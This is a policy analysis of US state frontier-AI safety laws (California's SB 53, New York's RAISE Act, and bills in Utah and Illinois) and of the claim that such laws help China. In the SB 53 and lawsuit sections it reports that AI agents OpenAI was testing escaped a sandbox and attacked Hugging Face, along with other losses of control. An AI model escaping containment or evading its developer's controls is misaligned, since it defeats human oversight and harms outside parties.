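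That is plausible for exports, but Bommasani and colleagues offered little evidence for it and did not compare the possible loss of customers with the drawbacks of delay. It also does not address the dominance doctrine, whose holders care much more about who builds the most powerful system first than about who sells the most. Still, Bommasani and colleagues did not assume that China was far behind. Their examples of frontier models in March 2025 included systems from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent alongside American ones, and they did not treat this as a reason to wait.

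They took seriously the concern that a patchwork of state laws would burden developers. They wanted states to align their rules to reduce that burden, and to leave room for federal action that protected consumers about as well as the state rules did.

Most of the report is about transparency, under the motto "trust but verify". Companies would use their own expertise to manage risks, but would have to disclose enough for outsiders to check the results. Bommasani and colleagues drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had misrepresented what they knew about the harms of their products while governments were deciding what to do. They said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

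Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. Bommasani and colleagues replied in the report that evidence includes modelling and sound prediction as well as harm that has already happened, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. They also pointed out that the companies' own test results had become more worrying since the veto. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Newsom had also objected to regulating by size, but Bommasani and colleagues wrote that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary".

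Transparency rules are also less likely than audits or licences to delay a model's release, because a developer can publish a document on the day it releases the model.

### What SB 53 requires and what it dropped

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers. Brookings estimated that this meant five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The main duties are:

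- **Safety framework.** A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, follow it and review it at least once a year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster summarised. According to another firm, Steptoe, the framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces risks and how it uses national, international and industry standards.
- **Transparency reports.** When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and limits. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.
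- **Incident reports.** A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours.
- **Whistleblower protection.** A company may not punish employees who are responsible for safety work and who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *What They Are Saying*, a press release issued after the bill passed, that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Such liability was one of several contested parts of SB 1047 that Wiener left out of SB 53.

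| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if an "unreasonable risk" remained | No ban, but the developer must follow its own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Modified copies of a model | Developer had to take reasonable care | No such duty |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
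| Largest penalty | 30 percent of the cost of training compute | $1 million per violation |

*SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the September text, called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. The state Senate had approved an earlier version 37 to 0.

These changes removed most of what an opponent could have blamed for a serious delay, especially the vague ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk". They also removed the duty over modified copies, which might have discouraged open-weight releases. Under SB 53, a company must run any pre-release test it has promised to run, but it decides what to promise.

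The weakness of this design is that a company can protect itself by promising less. It may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and gives a reason. So the law is unlikely to reduce the United States' lead by much, but how much danger it removes depends heavily on how ambitious the companies' own frameworks are.

SB 53 can still matter for a company that ignores its safety plan. *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew's article in The Information from the week of the signing, used Elon Musk's xAI as an example. The company had published a safety policy in August 2025 and then, Drew reported, violated it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. Before SB 53, breaking such a promise had few legal consequences. The new law could mean real extra work for xAI before a release, while a company that already kept its promises would notice little difference.

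SB 53 also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, though the cluster would need funding from a later budget. This partly answered Li's complaint that SB 1047 would hurt universities and small companies.

### OpenAI's letter and the replies

OpenAI made the foreign-rival argument much more explicitly in 2025 than in 2024. On 11 August, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about frontier safety rules generally, without naming SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that companies in China were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors "with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulations had held back California's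 aerospace and technology industries.

He proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state law if it had either signed a parallel set of commitments, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI was already working with CAISI, which tests models for national security risks, and had just announced that it would sign the European code.

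Lehane explained how a state law might help China, which most opponents of SB 1047 had not done. He was probably right that California would struggle to enforce its law against a company in China. But a Chinese company's advantage from escaping the law is only as large as the burden on its American competitors, and Lehane did not estimate that burden. He also wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, California's rules would have required little more of a company that had accepted the code. Any added burden would have to come from differences between the two sets of rules, and he did not identify any.

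Unlike China's 2023 rules for public-facing AI services, SB 53 does not require developers to pass a security assessment before a release, so it is less likely to delay a launch. The Chinese rules do less about catastrophic risks because they mostly target content and ordinary security problems, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

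The Space Race comparison depended on the disputed assumption that the regulations would impede innovation. Lehane's comparison to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that requires environmental reviews, was better. In a public post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) said the law had made it dramatically harder to build housing because people had not understood its broader effects when it passed. A modest-looking law can become a serious obstacle. But opponents of a building project can use the environmental law to sue and delay it, whereas SB 53 does not require any review to be finished before a release, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under it.

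Lehane's strongest argument for relying on the federal government was that some safety tests need sensitive information and national security expertise that states don't have. But SB 53 doesn't require the state to test models, so federal testing could coexist with a state requirement that developers publish information.

His proposal would also have given up much of what SB 53 was for. Wiener's office pointed out that the European rules have companies disclose their safety plans privately to a regulator, while SB 53 would make them publish the plans. The European code concerns models that companies offer in Europe, and California would have had no way of its own to enforce it. The state also could not easily have checked whether a company was keeping a voluntary agreement with a federal agency. The final law adopted a small part of the idea by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept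 a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least about as strict.

OpenAI also asked the state to spare small developers, and SB 53 largely did. Lehane had warned that harsh liability rules could push start-ups out of California, but the law created no new liability for harm and put its main duties on the largest companies.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly before it passed. It still preferred federal rules but thought AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Congress. It liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures, and said the bill would make compulsory what it and several competitors already did. It also argued that, without a law, companies building more powerful models would be increasingly tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with one another. Anthropic had a commercial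 interest in holding competitors to its own practices, as it had with SB 1047, but xAI's apparent breach suggests that the worry was reasonable.

Other supporters used the language of the race themselves. Bruce Reed, head of AI at the child-safety group Common Sense Media, said in a statement released by Wiener's office that for America to win, "Americans need to know and trust that it's safe". Mike Kubzansky, who runs the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, went further, saying that good guardrails "supercharge" innovation. Neither offered evidence, and the more modest claim that SB 53 would slow developers very little is easier to defend.

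Newsom answered the competitiveness objection when he signed the bill. Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* quotes him as saying that California had "proven" it could protect its communities "while also ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive". This claim was premature because the law had not taken effect. As with his veto a year earlier, his stated concern was the health of California's industry.

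### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the companies it covered already had safety frameworks, so they mainly had to adapt existing documents to meet the first deadline. In December, for example, Anthropic had published a framework written for the new law. Attorney General Rob Bonta had also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

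The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of an SB 53 violation within six weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced a case under the law over the release.

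Whoever was right, the law had not stopped OpenAI from releasing the model. No frontier developer appears to have publicly blamed SB 53 for delaying or withholding a model. This is limited evidence against the prediction that such laws slow companies down, because a company might not announce a short delay and outsiders cannot see what it would have released without the law. Opponents' broader fears also concerned stricter rules than these, so an uneventful year under SB 53 does not show that SB 1047 would have been harmless.

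SB 53's reporting duty had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reported that a day before announcing the break-in, OpenAI had disclosed another escape, in which an unreleased model posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Neither incident fell under the reporting duty.

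The reason lies in the law's definitions. Wiener's office had listed "loss of model control" among the events companies would have to report, but the statute counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was reported hurt. The statute also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, a category Wiener's office called a world first, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

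SB 1047's broader definition covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, as well as a critical failure of the developer's controls. OpenAI might well have had to report the July attack within 72 hours under that definition. Narrowing the bill made it cheaper for companies and easier to pass, but left the state with no right to be told about this kind of attack.

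In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, described the request as contrary to the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules.

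The request came almost exactly a year after Lehane's letter, and it is hard to square with the claim that state safety rules endanger the American lead. A company that thought SB 53 was letting China catch up would probably not ask for the law to cover more of its research. But OpenAI had other reasons to ask, since it had just suffered an embarrassing failure and a tougher law would also bind its American competitors. The request is therefore better evidence that OpenAI found the existing duties bearable than that further duties would do no harm.

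### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit seems to rest on older and more general laws than SB 53. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a provision on public nuisances. The caption and introduction don't mention SB 53. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) don't mention it either in their accounts of the legal claims.

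SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, and both allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's duties. If those policies were part of the framework that OpenAI had to publish, breaking them could violate SB 53.

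He seems to have seen difficulties with that route, since he is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua, when SB 53 allows up to $1 million. But the Unfair Competition Law has other advantages, because it covers far more kinds of conduct and lets a court add up the penalties for many separate violations.

Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed signs of their escape in the preceding weeks, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California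 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the remarks Boone quoted, Pusateri did not argue that the suit would help China.

OpenAI's disclosures are also in dispute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If these allegations are true, voluntary disclosure left out most of the incidents, and SB 53's definitions were too narrow to fill the gap. The state would have learned of them sooner under a broader reporting duty, but such a duty could not have stopped the July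 attack, which OpenAI had not noticed.

The suit also complicates the case against state frontier laws. The Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision would have applied to OpenAI even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53. They are also much vaguer than SB 53, which specifies what a developer must publish and when it must report. Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and such an order could slow the company more than anything in SB 53.

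## New York's RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, about three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Its sponsors were Democratic Assembly member Alex Bores, who had worked at the data company Palantir, and Democratic state senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores wrote his first draft in August 2024, while California's legislature was still considering SB 1047, and sent it to the major developers for comment, according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act, a state-level AI bill*. The bill did not require a shutdown capability, as National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) noted, but like SB 1047, it included a ban on releasing dangerous models.

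Opponents made different arguments against the RAISE Act to different audiences. In Albany, the state capital, they mostly predicted lost jobs, lost start-ups and fewer open-weight models. Nationally, a political committee with some of the same backers said the bill would help China win.

### The text that passed

Both houses passed the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Its duties fell on companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Such a company had to:

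- write a safety framework before deploying a model, publish a redacted copy, and show state officials the full one on request;
- keep records of its safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them;
- put safeguards in place against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and not deploy the model if doing so would create such a risk;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

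"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by either a weapon of mass destruction or a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention.

The ban on deployment was the provision most likely to cause a serious delay, because its test was as vague as SB 1047's. The company would have applied the test itself, since no official had to approve a release, but the attorney general could have challenged its judgment afterwards. A repeat violation could cost a company up to $30 million. Bores told CNBC that opponents fought the ban fiercely. He compared it to stopping tobacco companies from selling a product they knew caused cancer.

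Legislators had already removed several other duties by then. The bill the New York State Senate printed in March required a yearly outside audit, protected whistleblowers, voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its users, and set fines as a percentage of the developer's spending on compute. A second version replaced the percentages with fixed limits, and the final one dropped the audit, the whistleblower section and the rule on contracts.

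The final version also narrowed a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its model. Under the March version, a harm could count against the developer if its activities had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". The June version required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. Several of the best-known letters against the bill describe the earlier versions.

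### The case made in Albany

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, was the busiest opponent. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the network had signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 in 2025. It had also spent over $100,000 since June on digital ads against RAISE and other state bills, and its Google ads about RAISE had appeared more than six million times.

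American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a web page asking Hochul to veto the bill, warned that "hundreds of thousands of New York jobs" were at risk but gave no source for the number. It mainly argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect small companies, because the costs counted toward it would accumulate over a company's entire life and include all the research behind a model, so "every startup will eventually be covered."

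The total had no time limit, as the page said, but it included only the compute cost of final training runs for frontier models, not salaries or earlier experiments. A start-up that built applications on other companies' models would have added nothing to its total, however long it operated. The page also warned about distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's outputs and which could count as frontier models once they cost more than $5 million. But a company that made only distilled models would have needed about twenty at that price to reach $100 million.

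The network had earlier sent legislators a memo opposing several AI bills. In it, the network said that teachers and people who support victims of domestic violence could face legal trouble for using AI, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. RAISE itself put no duties on such people, because it regulated only large developers.

About thirty venture investors wrote to legislative leaders on 29 May, in a letter published as Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). They objected to the bill's audit requirement, arguing that qualified auditors were so scarce that waiting for one would delay development. A shortage of auditors was a fair worry, but the audit was a yearly check and not a condition of release, so a company that couldn't find an auditor would have broken the law without having to delay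 a model. The investors spoke for more than 2,000 AI start-ups in the city, very few of which could have been large enough to need an audit. The bill passed two weeks later without the audit requirement.

Nine organisations and individuals had made similar objections on 12 May, in a letter available as R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025). They cited the audit by its section number and objected to fines based on spending and headcount, which were in the March version. They also warned that the bill might require "affirmative approval" before a release, but none of the three versions did. A Syracuse professor made the same mistake months later in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, worrying that models would be delayed "as they await government approval".

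The same nine complained that the bill would regulate developers regardless of their physical location. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that companies would leave, since moving would not have freed them from the bill. The letter also raised the possibility that companies would hesitate to offer their best models in the state. The Chamber of Progress, which signed the letter, later called the bill "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, though the bill would not have covered most of them.

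Opponents had a stronger case on open-weight models, partly because some of the organisations making it represented companies that the bill would have covered. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) wrote on 3 June that developers cannot foresee what strangers will do with a downloaded model. It argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the engine's maker. It also objected to the rule on contracts, because open-source licences normally release the author from liability. Legislators dropped that rule within days, and the final foreseeability test moved closer to CCIA's position that whoever modifies a product is liable for the resulting harm.

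The AI Alliance (2025), whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle according to IAPP, wrote on 10 June that the bill would be "a de facto ban" on large open models in New York. It acknowledged that the bill would not regulate start-ups directly, but said they would suffer because large developers would stop releasing the free models that start-ups build on, or would write licences that excluded New York companies.

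This argument is coherent, and the final text only partly addressed it. Developers still had to test whether someone could misuse or modify a model to cause critical harm. A company can cut off a dangerous user if it hosts the model itself, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a risk that was reasonable for a hosted model might have been unreasonable for an open one. Still, "de facto ban" is an exaggeration, because the ban would have applied only where the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage was unreasonable, and the Alliance did not identify an existing open model that would have failed that test.

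### The sponsors' replies

Gounardes said he had designed the bill not to burden start-ups or academic researchers, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that it could be a risk to "smaller companies". Gounardes told Zeff (2025), in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, that this "misses the mark". He was right about nearly all small companies. But a start-up with little revenue and few staff can still spend heavily on training, and Transformer names Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, as a company that the bill might have covered. The sponsors wanted to cover such companies because a model can be dangerous even if its developer has no customers.

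Bores answered the threat that developers would withhold models from New York by telling Zeff that he saw "no economic reasons" for them to do so. New York has the third-largest economy of any state, and he considered the bill's burden fairly light. His reply is persuasive for the large commercial models, whose developers earn money from New York customers, but weaker for open-weight models, because a developer that gives a model away loses less by excluding one state.

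*Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), a joint statement by the sponsors, also accused large technology companies and venture capitalists of a "disinformation campaign". Some of the opponents' mistakes have an innocent explanation, because the bill kept changing and the May letters addressed provisions that were in it at the time. The American Innovators Network has less of an excuse, since it misdescribed the cost threshold after the text was final.

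### "Open the door for China"

None of these letters named China, but the super PAC Leading the Future did. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. In November it announced it would spend millions of dollars to defeat Bores, who was running for Congress. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that RAISE was typical of the state legislation that would hold America back and "open the door for China to win".

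Andreessen Horowitz was therefore backing one group that warned New Yorkers about harm to their start-ups and another that warned the country about China. It could sincerely have believed both claims, but each argument suited its audience. State legislators answer to voters for jobs in New York and can do little about competition with China. Leading the Future wanted federal law to override state law, and competition with a national rival is a reason for Congress to act.

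In a letter to Governor Hochul on 17 June 2025, the trade association NetChoice warned that the RAISE Act risked "ceding American leadership" in AI and harming national security (Hedger (2025), in *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*). Dazed reported that Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that the bill would hurt the United States while "our adversaries are racing ahead".

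Moffatt and Vlasto did not name a provision or estimate a delay. They could have cited the ban on deployment, the best evidence available to them. Hedger did better by arguing that vague terms such as "unreasonable risk" would push companies to spend money on compliance instead of research. He did not estimate how much, and he worried more about a general loss of leadership than about any particular competitor.

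*Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses*, an AI Alliance campaign page, made another version of the argument, claiming that foreign developers would be "out of scope" and so gain an edge over New York's. But the bill made no exception for foreign developers. It covered any sufficiently large developer whose model was available in New York, and Zeff named DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies it was meant to cover. The bill calculated training costs at American cloud prices, so a Chinese company could not have stayed under the $100 million threshold by buying cheaper computing at home. A foreign developer below that threshold would have been exempt, but so would an American one. The Alliance's complaint makes more sense as a claim that the bill would have been hard to enforce abroad.

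Bores said little in reply about whether the bill would slow American companies, and instead used China to argue for disclosure. Anthropic had just reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model in a large cyberattack. "Shockingly, they didn't have to disclose that," Bores said, and he wanted the law to require such disclosure from every major developer. If a rival is already exploiting American models, the government has a national security interest in hearing about it quickly. But this argument supports a duty to report incidents, not a ban on deployment.

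### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year. Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace RAISE's text with a near copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators refused, then won back a few stronger provisions. She signed the original bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

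| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was "unreasonable" | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Model acting outside its developer's control | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Generally reportable only if someone dies or is hurt | Same as amended RAISE |
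| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Yes |
| State body | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules | Office of Emergency Services |
| Registration | None | Ownership statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | None |

The amendments also cut the penalties to a tenth of what the legislature had passed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists an audit and whistleblower protection among the provisions the amendments removed, but legislators had already cut both in June 2025. Hochul's main concession to opponents was removing the ban on deployment. Without that ban, the law, like SB 53, contains little that could delay a release.

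The sponsors were pleased with the result, and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". His claim is fair on deadlines and supervision. The new office can add reporting requirements, and a large frontier developer may not operate a model in New York without filing its ownership statement. Filing is a registration rather than a licence, because the office does not judge whether the model is safe.

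However, New York copied SB 53's narrow definitions of the incidents that companies must report. The text that the legislature passed covered critical failures of a developer's controls, so it would probably have required a report of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The amended law probably would not, because nobody was hurt. It probably would not cover the cyberattack that Bores had used as his example either, so the shorter reporting deadline would be of little use in these cases.

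The amendments did more to address the patchwork argument than the sponsors' concerns. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta and had asked for a veto, welcomed the alignment with California as a step "toward reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC (2025)). Cooley thinks a harmonised approach to compliance is feasible, and the reporting deadlines support that view, since a company that reports every incident within New York's deadlines will also meet California's. The two laws could still diverge, mainly through rules the office writes.

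The rewrite did less to address the foreign-rival argument, and in one respect it made the problem worse. Hochul replaced the bill's compute-spending test with SB 53's revenue threshold. City & State pointed out that the old test would also have covered companies in countries such as China, which tend to have lower revenues. A Chinese laboratory with little revenue could now offer a frontier model in New York without the heaviest duties. So could an American start-up, but a conglomerate such as Alibaba could not, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. Still, if opponents were worried about unequal treatment of foreign developers, the version they fought would have treated foreign and American developers more equally.

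Hochul did not address that worry in her public comments when she signed the bill. "The federal government doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI," she wrote on X. "I do." Her choice of California's text suggests that she cared about consistency and industry's objections, but it isn't evidence that she was thinking about China.

### The campaign against Bores

Bores was running in the Democratic primary to succeed retiring Representative Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) describes the contest as a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI and puts total spending at $27 million. The two figures imply that committees supporting Bores spent about $19 million,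 more than twice as much as Leading the Future.

Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Lasher had 39 percent to Bores's 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted. Leading the Future could claim one of its first victories in a competitive race.

The result offers very little evidence about whether state safety laws help China. Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million to support him. The field also included Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, and the lawyer George Conway. With a margin of about four points, any of these factors could have decided the race. The attacks may have helped Bores, whose popularity surged after Leading the Future made him a target. The vote would be a verdict on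 the foreign-rival argument only if many voters had chosen between the candidates because of it, and there is no sign that they did.

Observers were cautious about what the spending had achieved. Adam Kovacevich, who had opposed RAISE as head of the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that it was "still pretty early" to call any of the strategies a success or a failure. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) said the loss did not mean that future candidates would avoid supporting AI safety.

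Spending on this scale could still affect legislation if it frightens other legislators, as Bores warned during the campaign that it would, according to Newsday (2026). A state senator who sees $8 million spent against the author of one AI safety bill may decide not to write another, even if she thinks the claim about China is wrong. The spending has not deterred Gounardes, who introduced a new bill in 2026, after Leading the Future had begun its campaign against his co-sponsor. The bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, concerns outside verifiers who would check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

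## Utah and Illinois, 2026

Legislators in Utah and Illinois took up similar bills in the first half of 2026. Both covered only frontier developers and put their main duties on large ones, using the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Utah's bill was milder in most respects, and it died without a vote by either chamber. Illinois's bill required a yearly outside audit, and only five legislators voted against it.

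| | Utah HB 286 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | None | From 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Child protection plan | Required for popular chatbots | None |
| Registration | None | Yearly disclosure statement, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Largest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |
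| Votes | 8 to 0 in a House committee | 52 to 5 in the Senate, 110 to 0 in the House |

### Utah's bill and the White House memo

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican and former Google salesperson, sponsored the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill would have required a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a new model. The developer would also have needed a separate plan to protect minors if it ran a chatbot that was likely to attract them and had at least a million monthly users.

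The bill did not ban the release of dangerous models. Before a release, a company mainly had to finish the summaries, which took little work once it had done the assessments. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) describes a $1 million cap on penalties, but that cap applied only to a first violation.

Fiefia's bill was stricter than SB 53 in one respect. It would have made a loss of control reportable if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. That definition comes closer to covering the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face than California's and New York's do.

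A House committee recommended the bill on 27 January with no votes against (Hawkins, 2026). On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) to the state Senate's majority leader. The one-sentence document said the office was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". It did not mention China, object to a specific provision or give a legal argument. According to a source quoted in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026), officials had urged Fiefia for two weeks to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

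The office may still have meant competition with China as part of the agenda. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had often spoken of that competition. But the White House did not tell Utah's legislators in writing that publishing safety plans would help a foreign rival.

Utah's Republican leaders came closest to making the foreign-rival argument. They said states should not legislate on AI development because companies might leave the country in search of laxer laws, according to Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. This warning is more relevant here than the usual one about companies moving to another state, but in Cabrera's account the leaders did not name a company or a country. A Utah state senator whose seat Fiefia was seeking reportedly expressed a worry about Utah rather than China, saying the bill would have driven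 the state "out of the AI innovation business".

House Speaker Mike Schultz raised a different concern, telling reporters that he understood the administration's objections to a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". The bill did not tell the federal government what to do. It excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let developers redact anything that might harm national security. Schultz may have meant that the whole subject should be left to the federal government, as OpenAI had argued when it opposed SB 1047.

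Before the memo, Fiefia had told a House committee that his bill would not touch development or micromanage algorithms. "Tell us how you're going to keep the public safe," he said of the companies, "and then if there's an incident, you report it." His description was mostly right, since each company would have written its own plan, though the plan also had to cover models the company was using internally. He told the House about a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life, and he blamed the company for releasing the chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor. He worried about a race between companies, which he thought led them to skip their own safety steps. When the White House opposed the bill, he responded that standing up for states' rights mattered especially when his own party was in power.

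The bill never got a floor vote. Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" it, which postpones a bill without a vote. *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (Utah Public Radio, 2026) puts the memo a few days before Snider's motion, but *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (FastDemocracy, 2026) shows that the House circled the bill on 5 February, a week before the memo. The memo therefore cannot have prompted the motion, although the private pressure on Fiefia had started by about then. The House left the bill circled after the memo, and on 6 March the bill went into the file of bills not passed (BillTrack50, 2026).

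House leaders were still open to some AI regulation. In February the House sent the Senate another Fiefia bill, this one on companion chatbots, Cabrera reported.

### What Illinois passed

State senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the frontier text of SB 315 on 11 May, and both chambers had passed it by 27 May. LegiScan's bill history, *IL SB0315*, lists the Republican leaders of both chambers among the co-sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

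Much of the Illinois law, including the safety framework and transparency reports, follows California's and New York's. The audit requirement is new. From 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, it must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. Illinois also goes further on whistleblowers. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who report concerns, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

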